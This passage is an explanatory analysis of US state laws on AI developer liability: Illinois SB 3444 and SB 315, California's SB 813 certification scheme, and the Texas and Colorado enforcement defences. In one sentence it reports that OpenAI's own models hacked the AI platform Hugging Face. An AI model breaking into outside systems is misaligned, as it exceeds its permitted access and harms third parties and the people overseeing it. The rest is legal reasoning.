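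### Publishing a protocol and following it

To qualify for the shield, a developer would have to publish a "safety and security protocol" and, when it released the model, a "transparency report". The protocol must give at least a "high-level summary" of seven subjects, including tests for critical harm, the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, cybersecurity and monitoring after release. The developer must state "whether and how" it will use outside assessors, but it may state that it will use none. It must also give examples of what it "may" do if a model crosses a danger threshold, but the bill does not require it to delay or cancel the release. The transparency report must identify the model and summarise the test results and the steps taken to address risks. The developer may redact both documents to protect security, trade secrets or "proprietary information",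 and need not explain the redactions.

The bill requires a developer not only to publish its protocol but also to have "adhered to" it "prior to the release of the frontier model". A developer that published a testing plan and then skipped the tests, even through carelessness, would lose its protection. PPC Land's summary of the conditions and the legislature's synopsis mention only the publication requirement.

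However, the duty to follow the protocol ends at release. Suppose a developer promises in its protocol that staff will review suspicious conversations about biology within a day. Six weeks after release, the company cuts the review team, and an attacker's conversations go unread. The developer still meets the condition because it followed its protocol until release. The victims would have to show that cutting the team was reckless, although the broken promise would be evidence of that.

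A developer could also qualify without publishing either document if it did not "reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated. This would exempt routine updates. The comparison must be with a model the developer has evaluated, which makes it harder for a series of small, exempt changes to add up to a much more dangerous model.

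A developer that has "produced" a similar protocol would also count as compliant if it agreed to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements for general-purpose models, or if it signed an agreement giving a US federal agency access to its models for evaluation. Signing the agreement would be enough, whatever the agency found. For these developers, the bill does not repeat the requirement to follow the protocol, so one that had skipped its own tests could argue that it was still protected.

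Developers would also qualify for the shield if they complied with another state's "substantially similar" framework. California already requires frontier developers to publish safety documents, and New York's amended law will do so from 1 January 2027, so the largest companies might have qualified without writing any new documents.

As with the RISE Act, only a court would check the documents, and only after a catastrophe. The shield also might not last, because the whole Act would cease to apply if the federal government adopted "overlapping requirements" for frontier developers, even if the federal rules included no liability shield.

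### Smaller developers and smaller harms

The shield would not cover a firm that builds on someone else's frontier model. Suppose a small software company turns that model into an agent that manages computer networks. The agent attacks a hospital's systems without being instructed to, equipment fails, and 150 patients are seriously injured, with losses of $4 million each, or $600 million in total. The patients can sue the small company for carelessness in the usual way because it has not trained a frontier model, but its insurance and assets total $20 million. If the frontier developer was also careless but had met the bill's conditions, the patients could recover nothing from it. They would share the $20 million, about $133,000 each, and they and their health insurers would bear the rest. With joint and several liability and no shield, they could have collected the other $580 million from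 the frontier developer.

A company that trained its own model below both thresholds would have had no protection either, even if its model caused the same disaster through the same mistake. The bill would therefore have protected the richest defendants but not their smaller competitors.

Smaller harms would remain under the ordinary law for everyone. The patient in the clinic case could still sue the doctor, the small company and the frontier developer, and the families who have brought suits over suicides could still sue too. The bill was valuable to a frontier developer because it covered rare claims that might be large enough to bankrupt it.

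Those are also the claims Weil most wants developers to worry about. According to PPC Land, he told Politico that companies need the threat of liability as an incentive to take such risks seriously. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, suggested requiring AI companies to carry insurance against catastrophes, which would give insurers a reason to work out how large the risks are. Compulsory insurance would also give the patients in the hospital example an additional source of payment, whereas the shield would remove one.

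### OpenAI's support and the rival bills

OpenAI publicly backed SB 3444 in April. Caitlin Niedermeyer, of its global affairs team, testified for the bill, warning against "a patchwork of inconsistent state requirements" and arguing that state laws can work if they help to bring about a consistent federal system. A spokesperson, Jamie Radice, said the company supported "approaches like this" because they reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. These are reasons for having the same safety rules in every state, but none is a reason for a careless developer to owe its victims nothing.

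Anthropic opposed the bill, although it would probably have qualified for the shield. Cesar Fernandez, who handles the company's relations with state governments, called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". That was an exaggeration, since developers would still have been liable for reckless conduct and for smaller harms. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported stricter legislation, cited its poll in which 90% of people in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability. As Wisor described it, the question did not mention the exemption's conditions, so the poll is weak evidence of what people thought of this bill.

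The bill's sponsor, Cunningham, wrote to Politico in April that the final version was "highly unlikely" to include "sweeping liability relief for AI developers".

Anthropic supported SB 3261 instead. Cutinello reported in *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* that Senator Mary Edly-Allen presented the bill to the subcommittee on AI and social media, which Cunningham chaired. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3261* (2026), it would have required frontier developers and large chatbot providers to write, implement, comply with and publish a "public safety and child protection plan". These requirements would have been mandatory, whereas a developer could have ignored those in SB 3444 if it did not want that bill's protection. Munis reported that SB 3261 would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death,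 bodily injury or severe emotional distress.

Edly-Allen had introduced a broader liability bill the day after Cunningham introduced his. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* (2026) covered claims against developers for defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. It would have treated a deployer as a developer if the deployer made a "material and substantial change" to the product. The small company in the clinic case might have met that test by turning a general-purpose model into a dosing tool.

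### OpenAI disavows the shield

In mid-May Niedermeyer sent the Illinois Senate written testimony that contradicted the general understanding of OpenAI's position. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," she wrote, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. She said OpenAI had supported the bill because it would help align state rules with national standards. She wrote that the company had been "silent" on the shield and that some people had taken this as an endorsement.

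The explanation fits press reports of her earlier testimony, which was about consistency between states, but it is harder to reconcile with the bill. SB 3444 requires a developer to publish a protocol and a report only if it wants the shield, so without the shield there was little else in the bill for OpenAI to support. Transformer reported that Cunningham had also described the bill as "an initiative of OpenAI".

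The bill's sponsor had already given up on the provision by the time OpenAI disavowed it. The Senate extended the committee's deadline four times, most recently to 22 May. On that day it sent SB 3444 back to the Assignments Committee, where the bill had started, according to the legislative history in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed another bill, SB 315, which would require independent audits of the largest developers. Transformer believed this was the first time OpenAI had endorsed third-party audits in a state bill. In August, OpenAI also called for a stronger version of SB 53, California's law on frontier AI safety. One expert told Fortune (2026) that stricter rules might help OpenAI keep its lead by hindering competitors. OpenAI also had a reputation to repair, because its own models had hacked the AI platform Hugging Face a month before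 it called for the stronger law.

A company can support safety rules without agreeing to pay damages. OpenAI had stopped defending a special statutory shield in Illinois, but in October it was still contesting its liability under existing law in the Florida State University suits.

### What the enacted law does about damages

Transformer traces SB 315 to SB 3261, but the final text had several sources. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)* (2026), the Senate took a bill from January 2025 and replaced its entire contents. The new title matched that of SB 3312. The final version omits the liability for harm to children that Munis described in SB 3261. The Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May, the General Assembly completed its passage on 29 May, and Governor J.B. Pritzker signed it on 6 July.

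From 2028, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must hire an independent auditor every year. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois as the first state to require such audits. The framework must cover how the developer identifies and responds to safety incidents. A company that stopped following that part after release would break the law, whereas under SB 3444 it could have kept its liability shield.

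The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves existing liability for damages almost unchanged. Section 30 states that the Act's duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and Section 25 says the Act creates no private right of action for violations. If a developer ignores its own framework and 300 people die, the families cannot sue for the violation itself, but they can still sue for negligence or over a defective product without having to prove recklessness.

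The Act lets a developer satisfy its duties by complying with a federal standard that the state has designated as equivalent. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls this a "safe-harbor provision", but the provision concerns only the developer's duties to the state and does not affect a victim's claim.

The new duties may help victims in court, because Illinois courts generally allow a jury to treat the breach of a safety statute as evidence of negligence. A developer would argue that the legislature ruled this out when it refused to create a private right of action. Victims would answer that they were suing under existing negligence law and using the violation only as evidence. No court has decided the point, because the Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

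The audits will also create documents that could help victims who sue. A large developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterwards. The public cannot obtain the state's copies of unredacted audits or incident reports through a freedom of information request, so victims would have to demand them from the developer during the lawsuit.

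Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the framework, audit and reporting duties, and the money goes to a state fund. The maximum is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, a first penalty would be at most 0.2% of that revenue. The ordinary damages claims that SB 3444 would have removed could cost the company far more.

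## California's SB 813 and protection through private certification

SB 813 began as a plan to let private organisations certify AI systems in California and to protect anyone sued over a certified one. The RISE Act and the Illinois bill would have protected developers mainly for publishing documents about their own work, whereas SB 813's protection would have required an outside body to approve the system first. The legislature replaced that protection with a single sentence about evidence before Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026.

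Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat from Pleasanton, introduced SB 813 in February 2025 as a bill about occupational therapists' records. He replaced its whole text with the AI scheme on 26 March, according to the drafts and voting history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026).

### How certification would have worked

The March 2025 text required the state's attorney general to designate at least one private certifier, called a "multistakeholder regulatory organization". An applicant had to submit a plan for auditing developers and dealing with serious risks, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models acting outside human control. The plan also had to cover incident reports, whistleblower protection, how long a certificate would last and which updates would require a new one. The attorney general would assess the plan, the applicant's staff and its independence from the AI industry, but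 could not change the plan. A designation lasted three years.

Each certifier would write its own standards. If the small company in the clinic case had applied for a certificate, the certifier might have required the company's tool to reject any dose outside the safe range, and tested whether it did. The certifier would have to withdraw the certificate from a model or application that no longer met its requirements. The attorney general could remove a certifier that misled the state in its plan, systematically ignored the plan, lost its independence, used obsolete methods, or certified a model that caused "significant harm".

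### An affirmative defence that worked like an immunity

Accounts of the March text differ on what kind of protection it gave, sometimes within one document. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 29 April, calls the protection "civil immunity" in its opening summary and an affirmative defence in its detailed description.

The bill offered defendants an "affirmative defense to liability" in suits over personal injury or property damage caused by an AI model or application. A defendant would win by proving that the model or application was certified at the time of the injury. The only exception was for claims of intentional misconduct.

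SB 813's protection was an affirmative defence in form, because the defendant had to raise and prove it. But the defendant only had to prove that it held the certificate. It did not have to show that it had taken care, or even that it was still following the certifier's standards on the day of the injury. In effect, the defence would have given immunity to careless and even reckless defendants. The RISE Act and the Illinois bill, by contrast, both left developers liable for recklessness.

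Any defendant, not only a developer, could also use the defence. The Judiciary Committee gave the example of a company that buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the victim's family could not recover damages from the company or the developer.

In the clinic case, a certificate for the dosing tool would have protected the clinic and both software firms. The doctor could have argued that it protected her as well, since a certified application had caused the injury. If a court agreed, the patient and her health insurer would have borne the whole $2 million. Under the RISE Act, the doctor's insurer would still have paid if she had been careless.

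The defence depended only on whether the developer was certified on the date of the injury, so a developer kept it even while the certifier was preparing to withdraw the certificate. Three advocacy groups that opposed the bill, including the Children's Advocacy Institute, pointed this out. The same rule could also deny the defence to a careful developer whose certificate had expired the day before an accident.

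### The case for private certifiers

Fathom, the AI policy organisation that sponsored the bill, argued that certifiers could revise their tests as fast as the technology changed, and that experts would write better standards than legislators. It also expected a good private standard to spread to other states without action by Congress. Its examples included LEED, a rating system for environmentally friendly buildings, and the private board that writes American accounting standards. A group of academics and civil society experts wrote to the Senate Judiciary Committee that nobody can forecast exactly what AI will be able to do or when, and that this makes it hard for a government agency to regulate.

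In April 2025 Dean Ball, who wrote the model transparency statute that would require some developers to publish a specification, proposed a similar scheme in his paper *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*. Private bodies, authorised and overseen by government, would certify frontier developers that chose to take part. Certified developers would be protected from tort claims over customers' misuse of their models, which was narrower than the protection in SB 813. The doctor in the clinic case used the dosing tool as its makers intended, so Ball's scheme would probably not have protected them from the patient's claim.

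Both schemes were voluntary, and legal protection was the reason to join. Certification costs money, and a developer that lets in outside experts may learn of faults it then has to fix. The bill's findings stated that a lower risk of lawsuits would encourage investment and promote "heightened care".

The Judiciary Committee doubted that developers needed so large a reward, and suggested that the trust of customers and government buyers might be enough. Fathom, the bill's sponsor, came close to agreeing in 2026. After the bill had lost its protection, it still argued that verified companies would gain an advantage over competitors, creating "a race to the top". Fathom had reason to defend what was left of its bill, but if it was right about the market, the protection was less necessary than the original bill implied.

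Its comparisons to LEED certification and accounting standards don't support the protection either, because those private bodies write useful standards without taking away anyone's right to sue. The owner of a LEED-certified building can still be sued if a balcony falls on someone, and a company that follows accounting standards can still be liable for fraud.

### Lost remedies and lenient certifiers

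The California Senate Judiciary Committee supported independent evaluation but objected to almost everything the bill attached to it. In its analysis, the committee argued that immunity forces injured people to bear losses they are not responsible for. It also argued that immunity makes injuries more likely, because a certified developer would have little financial reason to look for dangers beyond the certifier's minimum requirements.

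Deployers might even have reason not to check their certified software for faults. A fleet operator that found a fault and kept driving might face a claim of intentional misconduct, which it would have avoided by never investigating.

The committee also expected certifiers to compete by being lenient, because they would need to attract the firms they judged. A developer that mainly wanted the legal defence would choose a certifier that required two weeks of testing over one that required six, because both certificates would give the same defence in court. The legal protection made this problem worse than it is for an ordinary quality label. Customers may stop trusting a certificate if they learn it is easy to get, but a court would have had to give it full effect.

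The bill contained little to stop this. Each certifier would audit its own independence, including its board and its funding, and report the results to the attorney general. The worst penalty for a bad certifier was losing its designation. Fathom, which hoped to become a certifier itself, told the committee that probably only a handful of organisations were qualified. With so few certifiers, there might be less competition to be lenient, but the attorney general would also find it harder to remove one, because the developers it had certified might have no other certifier to use.

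Supporters had a partial answer, which was that the attorney general could remove a certifier after a certified model caused significant harm. One bad certificate might therefore end a certifier's business, a real incentive to refuse dangerous models. But removal was optional, the bill did not explain how the attorney general would monitor certifiers, and removing one would not compensate the people harmed.

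The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, asked why the defence was needed. If a certifier's standards are good, a developer can already tell a jury that it met them, and the jury may well decide that it was careful. If the standards are poor, the defence protects developers that met them anyway. The best reply is that a jury's decision comes years later and is hard to predict, while a certified developer knows its legal position before it releases a product. That is a reason to give certification some weight in court, but not a reason to protect a certified developer when it is reckless.

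### From a defence to a piece of evidence

The Judiciary Committee passed the bill 10–0 after McNerney agreed to weaken the protection. The provision on damages claims changed three more times before the bill became law.

| Version | Who could use it | Effect on a damages claim |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Any defendant | A certificate defeats the claim, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Developers only | The court presumes that the developer took reasonable care |
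| January 2026 | Nobody | None |
| July 2026 | Either side | An audit of the system is relevant evidence |
| September 2026 (enacted) | Either side | An audit is relevant evidence |

The May 2025 version replaced the affirmative defence with a rebuttable presumption. If a model was certified at the time of the injury, the court would assume that its developer had taken reasonable care. The claimant could overcome this with "admissible evidence the court finds contrary to the presumption". In the clinic case, an expert's testimony that any competent firm would have added a range check would probably have been enough. The presumption would therefore have made the patient's negligence claim only slightly harder, and it would not have affected a strict liability claim. The clinic and the doctor could not have used it.

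To address conflicts of interest, the same amendments required the attorney general to write rules on certifiers' boards, donors and income from certification. They also clarified that certifiers would certify particular models and applications, not companies.

The bill then stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee. When it came back on 5 January 2026, it no longer contained the presumption. The earlier change had answered the Judiciary Committee's objections, but the legislature's analyses do not explain this one. The Appropriations Committee passed the new version by 5 votes to 2. The vote is only weak evidence that dropping the presumption helped, because McNerney had also moved the choice of certifiers from the attorney general to a new state commission.

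The January version renamed the certifiers "independent verification organizations" and would still have had them certify models. But a certificate no longer had any legal value, and TechNet, a trade association for technology companies, complained that the scheme "lacks clear incentives". The Consumer Attorneys and the Children's Advocacy Institute were still listed as opponents in January, but not in *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection dated 1 July. By then, several groups concerned with child safety or AI safety supported the bill, and the remaining opponents were business associations.

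In June the bill became a plan for voluntary standards. The commission would publish a minimum standard for checking that a system complied with state law and an advanced standard for systems that went well beyond it. The Assembly committee's amendments in July added the sentence about evidence. In August the Assembly Appropriations Committee's staff estimated that the commission would probably cost tens of millions of dollars, and later that month McNerney removed the commission and its standards from the bill. The final version passed the Assembly 67 to 6 and the Senate 37 to 0.

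### What an audit is worth in court

The enacted law gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for designating verification organisations. The agency will approve these organisations but will not certify any AI system. The law states that it does not require anyone to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit, although *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) refers to "new audit requirements". On the day he signed SB 813, Newsom also signed AB 1405, a companion law that creates a state registry of AI auditors.

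Section 8898.4(b) contains the law's only rule about damages suits. If someone sues a company for harm caused by developing, modifying or using AI, an audit that followed a standard "identified under this chapter" counts as evidence "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law contains no liability shield, because it does not bar claims, cap damages or create a presumption in the developer's favour.

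Suppose the dosing company hired an auditor, who found that its testing procedures met a recognised standard. The company can show the jury the audit as evidence that it was careful. The patient's expert can answer that the auditor never looked at doses for people with weak kidneys, and the jury can believe either side. Much the same would happen without the new law, as the Consumer Attorneys argued in 2025. The sentence mainly prevents the patient from arguing that the audit is irrelevant and the company from arguing that it settles the case.

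The law's wording will cause some disputes. The July version referred to an audit "on the system or model", but the enacted law omits those words. A developer might therefore rely on an audit of its general procedures when nobody had examined the model that caused the harm, and a jury could reasonably give such an audit little weight. The law also leaves uncertain which standards count. It directs the agency to identify existing standards when it writes its criteria, but no state body has to publish standards for AI systems any more. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that the bill gave undefined standards significance in court.

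It is also unclear whether the sentence, which mentions only audits, covers verification. Anthropic, which supported the final bill, said that audits check the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law, while verification organisations have the expertise to test the models themselves. A court might decide that a verification organisation's test of a model's ability to help make weapons is not an audit, although it could still admit the results under the ordinary rules of evidence.

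Claimants may also be able to use the sentence, because the law rules out liability "solely for failure to comply" with a standard but does not stop them from offering that failure as part of their evidence. The Business Software Alliance also feared that voluntary audits would become "a de facto expectation". For example, if most makers of medical software had their products audited, a patient's lawyer would ask why the defendant had not.

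### Conflicts of interest in the enacted law

The rules on certifiers' independence loosened in the last week before the final votes. The version of 24 August excluded any organisation with "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company it assessed. Two days later an amendment removed financial dependence from that test. A verification organisation may now accept market-rate payment from the company, provided that neither the payment nor its amount depends on the result.

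This rule prevents the crudest kind of corruption, in which a developer pays an assessor only for a favourable report, but it doesn't remove the problem the Judiciary Committee described. An assessor that criticises a developer will be paid for this year's work, but the developer can hire someone else next year. Anthropic's policy framework, published in June and quoted by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, suggested government or pooled funding so that no evaluator would depend financially on one developer. The law Anthropic supported in August has no such arrangement.

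The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or removing a verification organisation. These must take account of misrepresentations, poor documentation, conflicts of interest and other failings. Unlike the 2025 versions, the bill does not list harm caused by a system that the organisation approved, although the agency might treat such harm as evidence of incompetence. Each organisation must report every year on its methods and changes in its funding, but it need not report how the systems it assessed performed.

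These weaknesses matter less than they would have under the March 2025 version of the bill, which would have let a lenient certifier's approval defeat a victim's claim. Under the enacted law, the victim's lawyer can tell the jury who paid the auditor and what the auditor failed to test. A developer that expects to be sued therefore has some reason to prefer a strict auditor, because a jury is more likely to believe one.

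### Who could pay for certification

No version of the bill set a price for certification. A developer would have had to pay the certifier, and its payments might have covered some of the state's costs, because the May 2025 text let the attorney general charge certifiers fees. The developer would also have had to spend engineers' time preparing for the audit, report incidents to the certifier, and get a new certificate after a large enough update. Much of this work costs a small firm nearly as much as a large one. If certification cost $500,000 a year, that would be 0.005% of revenue for a frontier developer with $10 billion in revenue and 25% for a dosing company with $2 million.

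The March 2025 defence could therefore have left the small company worse off than having no certification scheme at all. Suppose the frontier developer certifies its general-purpose model, but the small company cannot afford to certify its tool. The patient's claim against the developer fails. The small company might argue that its tool runs on a certified model, but a court could well decide that the uncertified tool was the application "in question". In a state with joint and several liability, the small company would have to pay damages it could otherwise have shared with the developer, or the patient would lose whatever the company could not pay. Larger companies could also have advertised a legal advantage that smaller competitors could not afford.

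Supporters could point out that the bill let a certifier design its plan for one part of the market, and that its findings promised "tailored pathways" for established companies and newer developers. A certifier that specialised in medical software could have reused its tests and charged each client less. But prices would have stayed high if too few certifiers entered the market, and in a 2025 letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and other business groups described the AI auditing industry as "virtually non-existent".

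The Chamber later raised the cost objection to SB 813 itself, warning that small and medium-sized businesses might lack the resources for several overlapping audit systems. The enacted law directs the agency to accept audits prepared for similar purposes where practicable, which should help companies that already have one. A small firm that skips the audit keeps the same legal defences as before. It may still face pressure to buy one, because a hospital can require an audit before signing a contract and an insurer can charge more without one. Illinois avoided much of this problem by requiring audits only from the largest developers.

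## Texas and Colorado defences against state enforcement

Texas and Colorado both passed AI laws that give a firm a defence if it finds its own violations, but only when the state's attorney general sues it for penalties. These defences are the weakest form of liability shield because they don't affect an injured person's claim for damages. The Texas defences have applied since 1 January 2026. Colorado enacted a stricter version in 2024, never enforced it, and has since passed a replacement with no defence for testing.

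### What Texas prohibits

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) mostly prohibits intentional conduct. Nobody may develop or deploy an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or with the intent to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. A disparate impact (worse results for one group than for others) does not by itself prove that intent. A few duties apply regardless of intent, such as a health-care provider's duty to tell patients when it uses AI in their treatment.

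Only the attorney general can sue under the act, although state licensing agencies may add their own sanctions afterwards if the attorney general recommends it. Before suing, the attorney general must send the firm written notice and wait 60 days. If the firm fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat, the attorney general cannot sue. Every firm gets this cure period, even one that has broken the law before.

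A firm that does not cure its violation owes the state $10,000 to $12,000 if the court considers the violation curable, and $80,000 to $200,000 if it does not. A continuing violation can cost another $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

### The Texas defences

A firm also escapes liability to the state if it "discovers a violation" through feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred, through testing, by following a state agency's guidelines, or through an internal review. Testing includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail).

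The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, publishes a voluntary framework for managing AI risks, with a supplement on generative AI. The act requires a firm to follow that supplement, or another recognised framework, only if the firm relies on an internal review to find the violation. A firm that finds a violation through red-teaming or a customer's complaint can use the defence without following any framework.

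The defence fits awkwardly with the rest of the act. A firm surprised by a test result probably did not intend it, so in most cases it has no violation to discover. The defence would help if, for instance, red-teamers found that an engineer had secretly tuned a hiring model to reject applicants of one religion. It would also help a clinic that learned from a patient's complaint that its staff had forgotten to tell patients about an AI tool.

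The defence does not require the firm to fix the violations it finds. Read literally, it would protect a company that discovered a violation in March and was still committing it in December. A court might well reject that reading, because the 60-day cure provision would then require more of a firm than the defence does. The attorney general could also argue that the firm "discovered" only the violations before March and committed the later ones knowingly.

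The act presumes that every defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter", without requiring the firm to do anything to qualify. But the presumption has little effect, because the act's prohibitions depend on intent and its disclosure duties apply however careful the firm was.

The rule on misuse matters more to developers. A defendant is not liable if "another person" uses its system in a prohibited way. If someone turns a general-purpose model into a chatbot that urges strangers to hurt themselves, the attorney general can pursue that person but not the developer, even if the developer had no safeguards. Taken literally, the rule would also protect a developer that built a hiring tool to discriminate, if an employer then used it that way. That would defeat the ban on developing such tools, so a court would probably limit the rule to misuse that the developer did not intend.

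### Colorado's 2024 act

Colorado's original law, the General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), required more of firms before it protected them. It covered AI systems that played a substantial part in important decisions about people, such as who gets a job, a loan or a home. Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination", which included unlawful disparate impacts as well as deliberate bias. A firm could therefore break the law without meaning to, and testing could reveal violations it did not know about.

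In a suit by the attorney general, a court would presume that a firm had used reasonable care if it had complied with its specific duties under the act. A developer had to tell its customers how it had evaluated the system for discrimination, what data it had used and what limitations it knew of or could reasonably foresee. A deployer had to run a risk management programme, assess each system's impact every year and explain adverse decisions to the people affected. The attorney general could still rebut the presumption, for example by showing that a bank had completed its assessment but ignored an obvious problem in the results.

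The act also gave firms an affirmative defence if they discovered a violation through red-teaming, an internal review or feedback they had encouraged, and then cured it. The firm also had to comply with both the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, or with an equivalent framework. The firm had to prove that it met all these conditions.

Suppose a bank's internal review found that its lending model was rejecting qualified older applicants. In Texas the bank would not have broken the AI act, because it did not intend to discriminate. In Colorado it would have had to correct the model, prove that it followed a recognised framework, and notify the attorney general within 90 days of the discovery.

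### Colorado replaces the act

None of this ever took effect. The act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 25B-004* moved the date to 30 June. In April 2026 xAI challenged the act on constitutional grounds, and the US Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. On 27 April a federal magistrate judge blocked enforcement, according to McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux*. The order did not decide whether the act was constitutional. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) explains that the court paused enforcement because the legislature was likely to replace the act.

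Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement on 14 May. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, called the original "pretty aggressive" in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026).

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* repeals the original 2024 act only from 1 January 2027, although LawFuel declared that the act "no longer exists". Until then the act remains on the statute book, but nobody is enforcing it. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce it over the summer, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado’s AI Landscape*, and Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported in October that enforcement was still suspended. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still expected the new duties to begin on 1 January. They could face another challenge, because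 the Federal Trade Commission suggested in July that federal law may pre-empt the new act too.

The new law mainly requires disclosure. Developers must give deployers documentation, and deployers must notify people, explain adverse decisions and offer human review where commercially reasonable. The legislature removed the duty to take reasonable care against discrimination, along with the presumption that a firm had met it. It also removed the defence for discovering and curing a violation.

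The only defence left in Colorado is a 60-day cure period, which expires in 2030. The attorney general must offer it only where a cure seems possible, and can withhold it from a firm that violated the law knowingly or repeatedly, an exception that Texas law does not have.

The replacement also affects some private suits, which the 2024 act did not. When someone sues under Colorado's existing discrimination laws over an automated decision, the court must divide fault between developer and deployer. Under the new law, the developer is liable only for uses that it intended, advertised, documented, configured or agreed to. If an employer ranks candidates with software sold for scheduling interviews, the developer is not liable "under this section". But the section preserves any separate liability under state law, so a rejected candidate could argue that her ordinary discrimination claim against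 the developer survives.

The law also voids indemnity clauses that would make one firm pay for the other's discrimination. A developer that discriminated through an intended use of its product therefore cannot pass the damages to its customer by contract, though it can still buy insurance.

### Damages claims and compliance as evidence

The patient in the clinic case can sue in either state as if these laws did not exist. A wrong dose is not intentional manipulation or discrimination, so the Texas act does not cover it. The 2024 Colorado act concerned discrimination, and its replacement exempts most health-care providers and their contractors from its disclosure duties. If a Texas clinic never told her that it used AI, the state could collect a penalty, but she would receive none of it.

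The Texas defences apply to "a defendant in an action under this section", which means a suit by the attorney general. A developer sued by the patient might instead cite another sentence, which provides that the act neither creates nor is subject to a private right to sue over a violation of the act "or any other law". The developer could argue that "any other law" includes tort law. The argument is weak, because the sentence describes what the act itself creates and does not abolish existing claims.

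Colorado's 2024 act contained the same sentence, along with an express statement that the act did not affect any other claim. The two were consistent only if the shared sentence did not affect tort claims. The act also limited the presumption and the affirmative defence to suits by the attorney general. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* has no express statement preserving other claims, which gives developers some room to argue that the shared sentence limits tort claims. Colorado's replacement for the 2024 act removes the doubt by preserving existing remedies, including those under "product liability law".

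A firm can still use its compliance records to defend a damages claim. A jury could treat the dosing company's compliance with the NIST framework as relevant but not decisive, much as it would treat an audit under California's SB 813. Colorado's new law states that compliance with it is "not a defense" under other laws. This provision stops a developer from arguing that compliance ends the case but does not prevent the jury from hearing about it.

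The patient may be able to use the same records. If red-teamers reported the dosing error six months before her injury, her lawyer would ask for the report, and it would be some of her best evidence. The company could try to withhold it by showing that its lawyers had commissioned the test to give legal advice. Neither state's testing defence made test results confidential in private suits.

### Whether the defences reward testing

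Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, sell hiring software with the same fault, which makes it reject qualified applicants over 50 twice as often as younger ones. Alder tests its product and finds the fault, but Birch never checks for faults.

Under the Texas act, neither company has committed a violation, because neither intended the result, so the testing defence does not help Alder. Testing may increase its risk. If someone complains, the attorney general can demand each company's performance metrics and "known limitations". Alder would have to hand over a damaging report, while Birch could truthfully answer that it has none. Although knowing about a disparity is not the same as intending it, the attorney general could cite the report as evidence of intent if Alder kept selling the product unchanged.

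Even if Birch has violated the law, it can wait for the attorney general's letter and avoid any penalty by fixing the problem within 60 days. It might not need this cure period, because a customer's complaint counts as feedback, which supports the same defence as red-teaming. Texas does reward testing before release, since the state cannot seek penalties over a system that nobody has deployed, but Birch would also avoid penalties before release.

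Colorado's 2024 act would have treated the companies differently, mainly because it required developers to document their evaluations. With no evaluations to document, Birch would have broken the act and lost the presumption of reasonable care. It could not have excused itself by saying it was unaware of a foreseeable risk. Alder could have used the affirmative defence if it had fixed the fault and followed the required frameworks.

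Within 90 days of discovering that its product had probably caused discrimination, Alder would still have had to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of. Those customers might then have stopped buying, and rejected applicants might have learned of the fault and sued. The act exempted some of the documents firms gave the attorney general from public-records requests, but did not expressly exempt these reports. Since Colorado never enforced the act, nobody knows whether the defence would have outweighed these risks for companies like Alder.

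The replacement makes Colorado's law more like Texas's. Developers previously had to disclose limitations that were "known or reasonably foreseeable", but from January they must disclose only known ones. Birch can therefore keep its list of disclosed limitations short by not testing. Not testing also makes Birch more likely to keep its right to a cure period, because the attorney general would find it harder to prove a knowing violation.

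Connecticut's new act instead lets courts treat proactive bias testing as a mitigating factor in employment discrimination claims, according to Arnold & Porter. Alder can get some credit for its testing in the suits where its test report could hurt it most, and the rejected applicants keep their claims.

### The cost of a compliance programme

Colorado's 2024 defence would have been easiest for large firms to use. A company that already followed the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 for its corporate customers could have claimed the defence at little extra cost. A ten-person company would have had to write policies, assign staff to risk management and keep records of both before knowing whether it would ever need the defence.

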